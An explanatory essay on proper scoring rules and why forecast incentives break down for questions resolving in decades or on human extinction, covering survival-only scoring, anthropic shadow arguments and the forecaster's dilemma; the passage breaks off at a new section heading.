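# Why forecasting incentives fail on questions that resolve in decades or never

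## How does a scoring rule reward an honest probability?

Forecasters can earn money or a reputation by publishing probabilities for future events that others then compare with what happens. Weather services, online forecasting platforms and research tournaments all work this way, and the theory behind the rewards is more than seventy years old. Researchers and policymakers now also want probabilities for much more distant events, such as a nuclear war before 2100 or the extinction of humanity. The usual reward is unreliable for those questions because someone has to be around to check the answer and reward the forecaster, who also has to be around to receive it.

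In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, asked 169 people about long-term risks to humanity. Some were specialists in those risks and others were superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy on earlier short-range questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but nobody can yet score the answers about the far future. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views as the risk of embarrassing feedback receded. The people most worried about artificial intelligence gave especially extreme long-range forecasts, but their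 short-range forecasts were not as extreme. This fits the suspicion, though it would also fit a sincere belief that the danger is some way off.

### The quadratic score

A probability forecast is a number *g*, between 0 and 1, that someone states for a yes-or-no event. The forecaster privately believes the probability is *p*, and the organiser wants *g* to equal *p*. Since nobody can inspect *p*, the organiser has to rely on a reward. A scoring rule is the formula that turns *g* and the outcome into points or money. The organiser can apply it only at resolution, when somebody establishes the outcome.

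The obvious formula, which gives forecasters points in proportion to the probability they assigned to the actual outcome, rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a help page from a large forecasting platform, illustrates this with the roll of a fair die. A forecaster who honestly states a 17% chance of a six can expect 0.72 points, but stating 5% raises that to 0.80, and stating zero raises it to 0.83. Shifting probability toward the more likely outcome raises the score more often than it lowers it, so the best report is almost always 0 or 1, even when the forecaster is uncertain.

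Meteorologists knew the temptation well. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote from the US Weather Bureau that forecasters often end up "playing the system", because it can be easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to work out the weather. Brier's remedy was to penalise the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The quadratic score, or Brier score, sets the penalty at (x − g)², and a convenient reward is 1 − (x − g)². (Brier's own version adds up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every penalty and makes no other difference.)

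The proof that this rewards honesty takes three lines. A forecaster who believes *p* expects the event with chance *p*, for a reward of 1 − (1 − g)², and expects no event with chance 1 − p, for a reward of 1 − g². So:

Expected reward = p[1 − (1 − g)²] + (1 − p)[1 − g²]

= 1 − p + 2pg − g²

= 1 − p(1 − p) − (g − p)²

The term p(1 − p) reflects how uncertain the event is and does not depend on the report g. The report affects only (g − p)², which is zero when g = p and positive otherwise. An honest report therefore has a higher expected reward than any other.

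A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) distinguishes this from a merely proper rule, under which another probability can score as well on average as the honest one, but never better. An example of a merely proper rule is one that gives a point whenever the outcome the forecaster ranked likelier happens. Someone who believes 70% can expect the same score from stating 51%, 70% or 99%, so the organiser learns very little.

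### How little a misreport costs

Suppose a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3 will be paid $1,000 × [1 − (x − g)²].

| Stated probability | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not | Expected payment | Cost of the misreport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | $510.00 | $910.00 | $790.00 | none |
| 0.31 | $523.90 | $903.90 | $789.90 | $0.10 |
| 0.40 | $640.00 | $840.00 | $780.00 | $10.00 |
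| 0.50 | $750.00 | $750.00 | $750.00 | $40.00 |
| 0.00 | $0.00 | $1,000.00 | $700.00 | $90.00 |

A misreport of 0.1 costs $10 in expectation and one of 0.2 costs $40, whatever the forecaster believes. Brier's original figures give the same result. In that paper's example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have a penalty of 0.42, and one who said 20% every time would have a penalty of 0.44. Brier's scale is double the one used here, so the difference of 0.02 becomes 0.01, or $10 in $1,000.

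These sums are small, and they shrink to almost nothing as the report nears the forecaster's actual belief. Being one percentage point off costs ten cents. The effect is clearest with the tiny probabilities typical of catastrophes: a forecaster who believes 1% and states zero loses ten cents of an expected $990.10, and one who believes 0.1% and states zero loses a tenth of a cent. A weak outside incentive can therefore move a report a long way. Suppose an audience rewards alarming forecasts, and each added percentage point is worth $2 to the forecaster in goodwill. The forecaster then does best by reporting ten points too high, which brings in $20 and costs $10.

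The flatness also occurs in strictly proper rules that don't use squaring. For any fixed report, the payment has two possible values, one per outcome, so the expected payment plotted against the belief *p* is a straight line. Each possible report gives a different line. Under a strictly proper rule, the honest report gives the highest line at every *p*, and the highest points across all the lines form a curve that bends upward and touches each line once. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some technical conditions, the strictly proper rules are exactly the ones that arise from such a curve. If the curve is smooth, it nearly coincides with each line around the point where they touch. In calculus terms, the first-order loss is zero at the truth and only the second-order loss remains (MacKay 2025, *Who has the best probabilities?*).

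Honesty remains the best policy when a proper score is multiplied by a positive constant or has a constant added to it, so an organiser can raise the stake to make errors more expensive. If the stake rises from $1,000 to $100,000, a forecaster who misreports a probability by 0.1 loses $1,000 on average instead of $10. But an honest forecaster's expected payment also rises a hundredfold, so the loss is still the same small fraction of it.

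Flatness also limits how much research the reward can encourage. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2020) analyses an expert who must state the probability that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow and can flip it today at a fixed cost per flip. The size of the error in the expert's estimate depends on which proper rule the organiser picks. For the $1,000 question, research that would move an estimate by 0.1, up or down, raises the expected payment by $10. If that research takes an afternoon, a forecaster who values the time at more than $10 will skip it and honestly report a first guess.

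### The logarithmic score

The other common strictly proper rule scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The expected score is p ln(g) + (1 − p) ln(1 − g). Its slope in *g* is p/g − (1 − p)/(1 − g), which is positive when g is below p, zero at g = p and negative above it, so the expected score is highest at g = p. Scores range from zero, when the forecast gave the actual outcome a probability of 1, down to minus infinity, when it gave that outcome a probability of 0.

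The quadratic and logarithmic rules differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. By Metaculus' figures, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% under the logarithmic rule scores 0.009 points more if right and 2.3 points less if wrong. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and misreports it by a small amount *d*, the expected score falls by *d*² under the quadratic rule, whatever the value of *p*, and by about *d*² / (2*p*(1 − *p*)) under the logarithmic rule. The logarithmic loss is therefore about 2*d*² for a belief of 50% and roughly 50*d*² for a belief of 1%.

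Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophe questions because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who declares something impossible that then happens, whereas a forecaster can recover from the same mistake under the quadratic rule. In practice, platforms soften the penalty. Metaculus accepts only answers between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, which keeps the worst score finite but prevents forecasters from reporting a probability as low as one in ten thousand.

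Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also discuss a more radical proposal, from scholars who want a rule that punishes underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates. These scholars accept some dishonesty in the forecasts because underestimating such a risk seems a much worse mistake than overestimating it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock reply that policymakers should receive an unbiased forecast and then account for the unequal stakes when they decide what to do. This seems right, at least where an honest forecast is available, because a policymaker who knows that the rule pushed forecasts upward has to guess by how much before using them.

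### What the proof assumes

The proof needs six things to be true. Most short-range questions come close to meeting them, and distant questions do not.

| Assumption | An ordinary question that resolves in 2100 | Human extinction by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody observes the outcome | Probably holds, very late | Holds only if humanity survives |
| The payment reaches the forecaster | Doubtful: the forecaster may be dead and the organiser gone | Fails if extinction happens, doubtful if it does not |
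| A dollar is worth the same whichever outcome occurs | Depends on the event | Fails: money is worth nothing after extinction |
| The payment comes soon enough to matter | Fails for most people | Fails for most people |
| The forecaster values money linearly | As for a short question | As for a short question |
| The forecaster has no other stake | Depends on the forecaster | Fails for everyone |

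Linear value means that each extra dollar counts as much as the last. This is needed because, in the $1,000 table, a report of 0.5 brings a certain $750, and someone who dislikes risk may prefer that to an honest report that pays slightly more on average but could pay less. Tournaments that give a prize only to the winner cause a similar problem. MacKay, who was leading a football-prediction tournament at the University of York with a few games to go, switched from the calculated probabilities to more cautious ones to protect the lead. Players just behind the leader have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate their probabilities and hope to get lucky.

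Economists have a partial fix for risk aversion, the binarized scoring rule, in which a better score raises the chance of winning a fixed prize. It works in theory, but Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found that telling people about its incentives made their answers less truthful, shifting them toward the middle of the scale. The proof assumes a forecaster who correctly maximises expected reward, which is an idealisation even for questions that resolve tomorrow.

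A stake in the event does not by itself change which probability is best to report. A homeowner who forecasts the chance of a flood will lose a house if the flood comes, but the loss is the same whatever probability the homeowner states. The loss distorts the report when it changes how much an extra dollar is worth to the homeowner after a flood. A stake in the forecast itself, such as a research grant that depends on sounding worried, distorts the report directly.

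If delay and death shrink the payment by the same factor in both outcomes, they can also leave the incentive for honesty intact, though they still weaken the incentive for effort. The outcome weight is how much a unit of reward is worth to the forecaster if a given outcome occurs, after accounting for survival, personal stakes and delay. The proof assumes that both outcomes have the same weight. Building on a 1982 result by the statistician Dennis Lindley, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) show in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that a strictly proper score generally stops being proper when the weights differ. They study an event that can happen at any time, where impatient forecasters care more about outcomes that trigger an early payment. Extinction is a more extreme case because its outcome weight is zero. Even the logarithmic rule's infinite penalty for wrongly calling extinction impossible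 would apply only when no forecaster was left to bear it.

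## Why does survival-only scoring make zero the best answer on extinction?

A forecaster who values a reward more after one outcome than after the other has the same incentives as someone with a different belief. Let the outcome weight be w₁ if the event happens and w₀ if it does not. Let S₁(g) be the score for reporting *g* when the event happens, and S₀(g) the score for reporting *g* when it does not. A forecaster who believes *p* then wants to maximise:

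w₁p S₁(g) + w₀(1 − p) S₀(g)

The multipliers w₁p and w₀(1 − p) need not add up to 1, so they are not probabilities. Dividing both by their total turns them into probabilities without changing which report is best:

q S₁(g) + (1 − q) S₀(g), where q = w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p))

This is the expected score of someone who believes *q* and values both outcomes equally. Under any strictly proper rule, that person does best by reporting *q*, so the forecaster who believes *p* also does best by reporting *q*. The formula follows from Lindley's 1982 lemma, which Hoga and Lehmann build on.

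The arithmetic is easier in odds, because the best odds to report are the forecaster's own odds multiplied by w₁/w₀. A 20% belief is odds of 1 to 4. If money would be worth a tenth as much after a catastrophe, the best odds to report are 1 to 40, or about 2.4%. The table gives the best report for other beliefs and weights.

| True belief | Reward worth ten times as much after the event | Worth the same | Worth half | Worth a tenth | Worth nothing |
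| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 5% | 34.5% | 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 20% | 71.4% | 20% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 0% |
| 50% | 90.9% | 50% | 33.3% | 9.1% | 0% |
| 90% | 98.9% | 90% | 81.8% | 47.4% | 0% |

The "ten times" column describes people whose forecasts get attention mainly after disasters. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that if the public judges forecasters only after a catastrophe, always predicting calamity becomes worthwhile. Their examples include the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

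Lerch and colleagues also simulated 10,000 observations and compared the best possible forecast with one that added a large constant to it. Over all the observations, the inflated forecast had a mean squared error about ten times as large (6.96 against 0.67). But its error was smaller among the highest 5% of observations (1.61 against 2.12), so scoring only those extreme cases would have favored the worse forecast.

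### Extinction

Extinction belongs in the last column. Under survival-only scoring, rewards arrive, or matter, only if humanity survives to the resolution date, so w₁ is zero. The best report is then zero for every belief below certainty. (Someone certain of extinction expects no reward whatever they report, so no report is better than another.)

Under the $1,000 quadratic reward from the previous section, a forecaster who believes extinction has a 20% chance expects to earn more by reporting zero. An honest report of 20% pays $960 if humanity survives. The forecaster puts the chance of survival at 80%, so the expected payment is $768. A report of zero pays the full $1,000 with the same 80% chance, for an expected payment of $800. The forecaster loses nothing by ignoring the risk of extinction, because no one would be alive to receive a payment if it happened.

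A forecaster who believes the chance of extinction is 20% gains $32 by reporting zero instead. The gain is $125 for someone who believes 50%, but only ten cents for someone who believes 1%. Most forecasters who put extinction at around 1% would probably not lie for ten cents, but they would not gain anything by being honest either.

A flat fee for taking part doesn't repair the incentive, because it adds the same amount to every report and leaves zero $32 ahead of 20%. A larger stake widens that gap in proportion. A harsher penalty for missing an extinction doesn't help either, because it would apply only in the outcome where penalties have no weight for the forecaster. If a milder catastrophe left money worth a tenth as much, the organiser could in principle restore honesty by making the reward in that outcome ten times as large, but would need to know the forecaster's weights to do so.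 No increase in the reward can correct for extinction, because the forecaster gives money in that outcome zero weight.

No scoring formula can reveal a forecaster's belief if the reward depends only on the report and reaches only survivors. If the reward for reporting *g* is h(g), a forecaster who puts the probability of extinction at *p* expects (1 − p) × h(g). Changing *p* scales the expected reward for every report by the same factor, so the report that makes h(g) largest is best whether *p* is 1% or 90%. An optimist and a pessimist therefore have the same best answer, and the organiser cannot tell them apart. To do so, the organiser needs a payment made before the outcome, as in a bet that pays the pessimist in advance.

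Some scoring rules focus on one region of outcomes and remain proper. Lerch and colleagues review two that build on the logarithmic score. The conditional likelihood score divides the probability of the actual outcome by the probability that the forecaster gave to the region of interest. If that region is "humanity survives", the score on a yes-or-no extinction question is the logarithm of a number divided by itself, which is always zero. Every answer then earns the same score, so the forecaster no longer gains by lying but gains nothing by being honest either. The censored likelihood score avoids this by adding a term for outcomes outside the region, but on this question that term would apply only after extinction.

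Lehmann (2025) gives a workplace example of the same incentive in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*. A manager asks an employee for the probability that their firm will go bankrupt next quarter. If the firm pays for the answer only after the quarter ends, the employee can expect no payment if it goes bankrupt, and so has a strong incentive to report zero, whatever the true risk. Lehmann compares the employee to experts on pandemics, who would have little interest in a reward paid after a global catastrophe.

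Unlike the organiser of an extinction forecast, the manager can make sure the employee is paid even if the firm fails, by having the firm deposit the money with a bank. The remaining distortion would come from the employee's circumstances, since a person who has just lost a job may need the money more.

Doubt about whether payment will arrive is harmless if it is the same for both outcomes. Lehmann gives the example of experts who predict whether each of ten studies will replicate, when the organiser might have the budget to rerun only one. The experts still do best by reporting what they believe, as long as the choice of which study to rerun does not depend on the results. Survival-only scoring does not meet this condition because the outcome itself determines whether anyone pays.

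### Other questions about the far future

Survival-only scoring also affects forecasts on subjects other than extinction. Suppose a forecaster gives a new technology a 60% chance of arriving by 2100, and thinks that it has a 30% chance of causing extinction if it does arrive. To keep the sum simple, nothing else threatens humanity. There are three possible futures:

- The technology arrives and humanity survives: 42%.
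- The technology arrives and humanity dies out: 18%.
- The technology does not arrive: 40%.

The forecaster can collect a reward only in the first and last of these futures, which have a combined probability of 82%. The technology arrives in 42 out of 82 of them, or about 51%, so the forecaster does best by reporting 51% despite believing 60%. The outcome-weight formula gives the same answer with a weight of 0.7 for arrival, because the forecaster has a 70% chance of living to be paid after it, and a weight of 1 for non-arrival. With the $1,000 quadratic reward, reporting 60% instead of 51% lowers the forecaster's expected reward by about $6.

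The organiser gets the probability of arrival given that humanity survives. This report is too low for anything that makes extinction more likely and too high for anything that makes it less likely. Suppose a treaty has an even chance of adoption, and the extinction risk is 2% with the treaty and 10% without it. The best report on adoption is then about 52%. Reports on events unrelated to extinction aren't distorted, because survival is equally likely whether or not those events happen.

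Some questions are deliberately scored only if a condition holds. "Conditional pairs" on Metaculus ask for the probability of one event if another happens, and separately if it doesn't. Metaculus annuls each question whose condition turns out false and gives no score for it, so forecasters have reason to consider only the cases where the condition holds. A question about 2100 has a similar but unwritten condition, that somebody is there to resolve it.

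Whether this matters depends on how the forecast is used. A pension fund planning payments for 2100 needs to know about the futures in which there are pensioners, so 51% is the right figure for it. A regulator deciding whether to restrict the technology needs the 60%, because the 51% leaves out the cases that a restriction might prevent. The regulator can't calculate the 60% from the 51% without knowing how likely extinction is with and without the technology, and survival-only scoring fails to elicit those probabilities.

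### Do forecasters act on the incentive?

At least some forecasters have noticed that survival-only scoring rewards a forecast of zero. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (Tamay, 2021), posted on an effective altruism forum, collected Metaculus forecasts of disasters before 2100. In February 2021 a reader called Linch replied with a warning and quoted a Metaculus commenter who advised giving extinction the lowest possible probability, because the forecaster gets as many points as possible if humanity survives, and "if it is extinguished, no one will be interested in the outcome". The commenter labelled this "pseudo humorous", but Linch suspected that some forecasters took such advice seriously.

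An earlier exchange, in 2020, had raised the same suspicion. One very active Metaculus user hoped that people who talked about betting low on extinction were joking. Another thought that several of them meant it and cared more about feeling clever than about the consequences of a bad forecast. Both users knew the platform well, but these were their impressions, and they gave no count of how many people behaved this way.

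Metaculus replaced its old points in late 2023, but the incentive remains. One of the new scores, the Baseline score, uses the logarithmic rule to compare a forecast with a 50% guess. By Metaculus' figures, a forecaster who lowers an extinction forecast from 1% to 0.1%, the lowest the platform allows, gains about one point if humanity survives. The forecaster loses 333 points if humanity dies out, but no leaderboard would exist to record the loss. Metaculus also averages scores over a question's planned lifetime, with zeros for any time left after an early resolution. This discourages forecasters from exaggerating the chance that something happens soon, but they are still scored only if humanity survives.

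Another reader, Pablo, doubted that the supposed best strategy was worth following. He argued that by 2100 the forecaster will almost certainly be dead, or Metaculus will have closed, or the points will have lost their value, so even slight concern for accuracy should outweigh the small expected benefit. He later roughly estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists in 2100, a 1% chance that the user is alive and a 15% chance that a living user still cares, which multiply to about one in ten thousand. Linch thought the chance of being alive was somewhat higher.

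Extending the earlier example supports Pablo's point. Suppose the forecaster who believes 20% dislikes lying and would pay $1 to avoid a misreport of ten percentage points, and that this dislike grows with the square of the misreport. If the $1,000 reward is sure to reach a surviving forecaster, who values it in full, the best balance between money and honesty is to report about 2.2%. If the reward has only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of reaching a surviving forecaster who still wants it, the best balance is 19.98%. With a long delay, zero still earns the highest score, but the expected reward is too small to outweigh the forecaster's dislike of lying.

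This is only partly reassuring, since a forecast for 2100 then depends almost entirely on the forecaster's goodwill. It is even less reassuring on shorter questions, such as extinction within five years, because most forecasters can expect to be alive to enjoy their scores if humanity survives. Pablo conceded that the argument for reporting zero may have some force on these questions, and worried that discussing it in public could spread the habit. Hoga and Lehmann found that Metaculus users respond to a milder imbalance between outcomes, on questions that can resolve early. The vast majority of the forecasts in their data looked less than a year ahead.

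It is hard to tell whether these forecasts are sincere. About 1,800 forecasters have answered the Metaculus question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, by jzima (2017), and the community forecast is 1%. That is ten times the lowest forecast now allowed, which suggests sincerity, but in 2020 the minimum was 1%, so anyone who followed the cynical advice then would have entered 1% too. The community forecast gives newer forecasts more weight, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

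Separate forecasts for each cause give better evidence of sincerity. Tamay's figures for September 2023 give a 3.39% chance of near-extinction (the loss of at least 95% of the population) by 2100 from artificial intelligence, and a 0.06% chance from nuclear war. The figure for artificial intelligence had been 1.56% in June 2022. If everyone had been maximising their score, all the forecasts would have stayed near the minimum, whatever the cause and whatever the news. Many users were evidently reporting something close to what they believed. They may still have lowered their forecasts. If everyone cut their odds by the same factor, artificial intelligence would still look far more dangerous than nuclear war, but both figures would be too low.

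In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on long-term risks, five of the 157 forecasts of extinction by 2100 were exactly zero, and all five came from superforecasters. Superforecasters know scoring rules well, but the tournament did not score its long-range questions on survival, so nobody had that incentive to answer zero.

Rounding is a more likely explanation for the zeros. People who have spent years forecasting under quadratic scores lose almost no score by rounding one in a thousand down to zero, and may do so out of habit. The pattern across questions also fits rounding better. Seven of 163 forecasts were zero for extinction from artificial intelligence, and ten of 161 for extinction from nuclear war. A participant who wanted only to look good among survivors would have put zero for extinction from any cause and from each separate cause. Someone who rounds small numbers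 would put zero more often for narrower, less likely events, though with so few zeros the difference could easily be chance.

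## Do optimists look more accurate in every world where someone can check?

A forecaster who is paid only if humanity survives does best to report zero. Forecasters who ignore that incentive and answer honestly face a related problem later, when other people judge them by their scores. Suppose one forecaster gave extinction within ten years a 1% chance, another gave it 30%, and both meant it. This is how they would score:

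| | Optimist (1%) | Pessimist (30%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quadratic penalty if humanity survives | 0.0001 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic score if humanity survives | −0.01 | −0.36 |
| Quadratic penalty if humanity dies out | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Logarithmic score if humanity dies out | −4.61 | −1.20 |

Under both scoring rules, the optimist does better if humanity survives and the pessimist does better if it dies out. Nobody would be alive to check the scores after extinction, so the optimist looks more accurate in every world where someone can check, whether the true risk was 1%, 30% or 90%. If the risk was 30%, the pessimist had the better expected score, with an average quadratic penalty of 0.21 against the optimist's 0.29, but those averages include the cases in which nobody is left to check.

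Calibration checks have the same flaw. To test a forecaster's 30% forecasts, an evaluator collects all the events the forecaster put at 30% and counts how many happened. For extinction the count is always zero, so even a perfectly informed pessimist seems to have exaggerated.

### How much does survival favour the optimist?

The optimist's lead is some evidence in the optimist's favour. The optimist gave survival a 99% chance and the pessimist gave it 70%, so survival favours the optimist by a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.70, or about 1.4. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the optimist a 59% chance of being right. The gap between their logarithmic scores, 0.35, is the natural logarithm of the same ratio. Lerch and colleagues use this link to explain why the ordinary logarithmic score is so good at distinguishing better forecasts from worse ones. Extinction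 would have been much stronger evidence, favouring the pessimist by 30 to 1, but nobody would have been alive to use it.

A thought experiment with 1,000 inhabited planets can test whether the ranking is biased. The true risk of extinction within ten years is 1% on half of them and 30% on the other half. After ten years, about 495 of the low-risk planets and 350 of the high-risk planets still have people on them, and the optimist ranks first on all 845. The optimist was right on 495 of those, or 59%. Survivors who give the optimist a 59% chance of being right are therefore unbiased, but those who treat the ranking as proof that the risk was 1% are wrong on 41% of the surviving planets.

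Optimists rank higher on every planet that survives, so the ranking adds no evidence beyond the fact that the planet survived. It misleads only people who read it like an ordinary league table, where the order is informative because it could have come out differently.

### Can people learn from their own survival?

Some researchers doubt that survivors can use their survival as evidence at all. The forum post *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* describes, and rejects, an argument that getting through the Cold War is no evidence that it was safe. According to that argument, even if 99% of possible worlds had blown up, anyone asking how dangerous it was would be in a world that had not.

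Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom give a more careful version in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). They consider a disaster, such as a huge volcanic eruption, that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Among the histories in which humanity survives, one in eleven contains the disaster. Survivors who relied on the historical record would therefore put its chance at about 9%, too low by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as the disaster becomes deadlier, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in historical estimates of the chance of events that would certainly kill everyone.

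Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this calculation starts from a known 50% risk, whereas survivors are trying to find out what the risk is. If it really were 50%, a planet would have a 55% chance of getting through each period, and only about one planet in 400 would get through ten. A long history is therefore evidence that the risk is lower. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel. Suppose eruptions have a chance P in each generation, people survive each eruption with chance q, and the record shows k eruptions in n generations, none of them fatal. The probability of that record is proportional to:

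Pᵏ × qᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The term qᵏ does not depend on P, so deadliness does not affect the estimate of P. The value of P that best fits the record is k/n, the same as for a coin that landed heads k times in n flips.

Thomas also examines the familiar comparison with survivorship bias. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the absence of fatal heart attacks among them is no evidence about the diet. It would be strong evidence if the researcher had picked ten people at random when they were young and all of them had reached 100. A published forecast resembles the second case, because the forecasters gave their probabilities first and nobody selected the Earth afterwards for having survived.

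A defender of the sceptical view can answer that people could never have observed the Earth's destruction. Thomas replies by imagining a Martian who watches the Earth from safety and could have seen it destroyed. The Martian should clearly count the Earth's survival as evidence of low risk, and people on Earth know the same facts, so they should too. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, another forum post, makes the same point with a game of Russian roulette in which a player who picks up one of two guns and survives can conclude that it was more likely the safer one.

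Much of the remaining dispute concerns how long observers take to evolve. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use humanity's 200,000-year history to argue that the yearly risk from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. They worry that a species may need a long time to develop science, in which case any scientist would find a long history of survival, whatever the risk. In most of their models this weakens the evidence only slightly. In the most extreme one, where science always takes a fixed time to arrive, the years before it arrives provide no evidence about the risk, but the later years still count in full, and a forecast about extinction covers only those later years.

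The two main principles for reasoning about one's own existence also agree on the basic case. Under one, people reason as if they were a random draw from everyone who ever lives. Under the other, they give extra weight to theories on which more people exist. In the comments on Rose's (2024) forum post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a reader named Trammell worked through a world that lasts at most two years, where the risk of extinction after the first is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. For someone alive in the second year, both principles lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 36%, which is the ordinary answer. Another reader, Finnveden, showed that the first principle gives 39% if there are two such planets. The probability would stay at 50% only if people compared themselves solely with others living at the same stage of history, and neither reader knew of anyone who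 had argued for that.

The wider debate is still open. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) defend a principle under which a person's existence is very little evidence about how common life is in the universe. Yet they too accept that someone who survives a worldwide calamity has some evidence that a large share of humanity also survived. I find the case for counting survival as evidence much stronger than the case against, but a likelihood ratio of 1.4 is small either way.

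### What happens to reputations and weighted averages?

Small advantages add up if the question recurs. Suppose each of the two forecasters repeats the same forecast every decade, and an organiser averages the forecasts, weighting each by how well it predicted past survival.

| Decades survived | Chance of this if the optimist is right | Chance of this if the pessimist is right | Weight on the optimist | Weighted forecast for the next decade |
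| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 50% | 15.5% |
| 1 | 99% | 70% | 59% | 13.0% |
| 3 | 97% | 34% | 74% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 95% | 17% | 85% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 90% | 3% | 97% | 1.9% |

As long as anyone survives to calculate it, the weighted forecast can only fall. This fall is justified if the risk is the same every decade, because humanity would have had only a 3% chance of surviving the century if the pessimist were right. But if an organiser keeps only the top scorer, the forecast drops from 15.5% to 1% after one decade, when the evidence supports 13%.

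Organisers can also count the same evidence more than once. If a platform asks ten near-identical questions about extinction in the same decade and no extinction occurs, the optimist gets ten good scores from one outcome. Treating those scores as independent turns a ratio of 1.4 into one of 32.

The ranking also rewards more extreme optimism. A forecaster who says zero ranks above one who says 0.1%, who ranks above one who says 1%. This order holds from the first decade, although it would take about 250 decades of survival for the evidence to favour 0.1% over 1% by even 10 to 1.

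Past survival is also a poor guide when the risk changes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their bound to natural causes because earlier humans never faced nuclear or biological warfare. If a pessimist expects the danger to arrive with some future technology, decades without a catastrophe before then are not evidence against the forecast, but an evaluator who lumps all pessimists together may discount it along with the others.

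An individual forecaster mainly risks their reputation. Someone who honestly gives extinction a 30% chance expects to look wrong 70% of the time and can never look right, which is a reason to report a lower number or say nothing. The damage is small when extinction is one question among many. A penalty of 0.09 on one question in a hundred raises the average by less than 0.001. Superforecasters earned their records on ordinary short-range questions, so this effect did not influence who became one. It would matter much more for a panel whose members were chosen on extinction questions alone.

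### When do pessimists look better?

Milder disasters leave people alive to check the forecasts, and the pessimist can then look more accurate. Suppose a financial crisis strikes in 5% of years. A careful forecaster says 5% every year and an alarmist says 90%. Over all years, the careful forecaster's average quadratic penalty is about 0.05 and the alarmist's is about 0.77. In crisis years alone, the penalties are 0.90 and 0.01, so the alarmist looks far more accurate to anyone who checks forecasts only after a crisis.

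Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They note that after the 2008 crash the press attributed superior ability to economists who had predicted it, under headlines such as the Guardian's "He told us so".

The distortion can arise even when nobody exaggerates on purpose. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop where someone asks whether the sales forecast was good after strawberries run out by midday. Even a well-calibrated forecast will tend to look too low on days when the shop sells out.

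How much an alarmist can gain by exaggerating depends on how predictable the events are. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, the best forecast still ranked first among extreme cases when most of the variation was predictable, but an exaggerated forecast beat it when little was. They advise grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome. An evaluator would take every year in which the forecaster gave a 5% chance of a crisis, including years without one, and count the crises. This works for financial crises but not for extinction, because the count is always zero.

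Pessimists can also look better because it is too early to judge. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) discusses the US Geological Survey's 30-year earthquake forecasts for California, published in 2008. In 2019, earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck an area where the forecast chance of one above 6.7 was below 10%. That looks like an underestimate, but the areas that have stayed quiet cannot count in the forecast's favour until 2038.

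Lehmann found the same effect in data on 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions. Only 35 of them had deadlines that were still in the future, but including those 35 made events appear 1.47 percentage points more frequent relative to the forecasts. Excluding every question whose deadline has not passed fixes this. A question about nuclear war before 2100 will therefore favour pessimists if anyone scores it early, but can be scored fairly after 2100 if people are around to do it. Waiting does not help with questions about extinction, because nobody would be left to record that it had happened.

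Near misses give pessimists some chance to be proved right. Thomas considers disasters that each have a 10% chance of ending all life, so about nine in ten leave survivors who can record them. If the pessimist gave such a disaster a 30% chance and the optimist gave it 1%, they gave a disaster with survivors chances of 27% and 0.9%, so observing one favours the pessimist by 30 to 1.

A near miss is less helpful when the forecasters disagree about how likely a disaster is to cause extinction. Suppose they expect equally many disasters, but the optimist thinks each has a 1% chance of killing everyone and the pessimist thinks 30%. Every disaster that humanity survives then favours the optimist by 1.4 to 1, and again the only evidence that would favour the pessimist is an extinction, which would leave nobody to collect it.

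## How do a forecaster's own stakes distort the stated probability?

People who know enough about an event to forecast it often have a lot to gain or lose from it. An engineer who inspects a dam may live downstream, and an economist who forecasts a crash may have savings in shares. Even if both are certain to survive and collect their reward, the event may change what the reward is worth to them. Economists call this state-dependent utility. It distorts forecasts in the same way as survival-only scoring, usually less severely but in a direction that is harder to predict.

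### A husband who bets on his wife's operation

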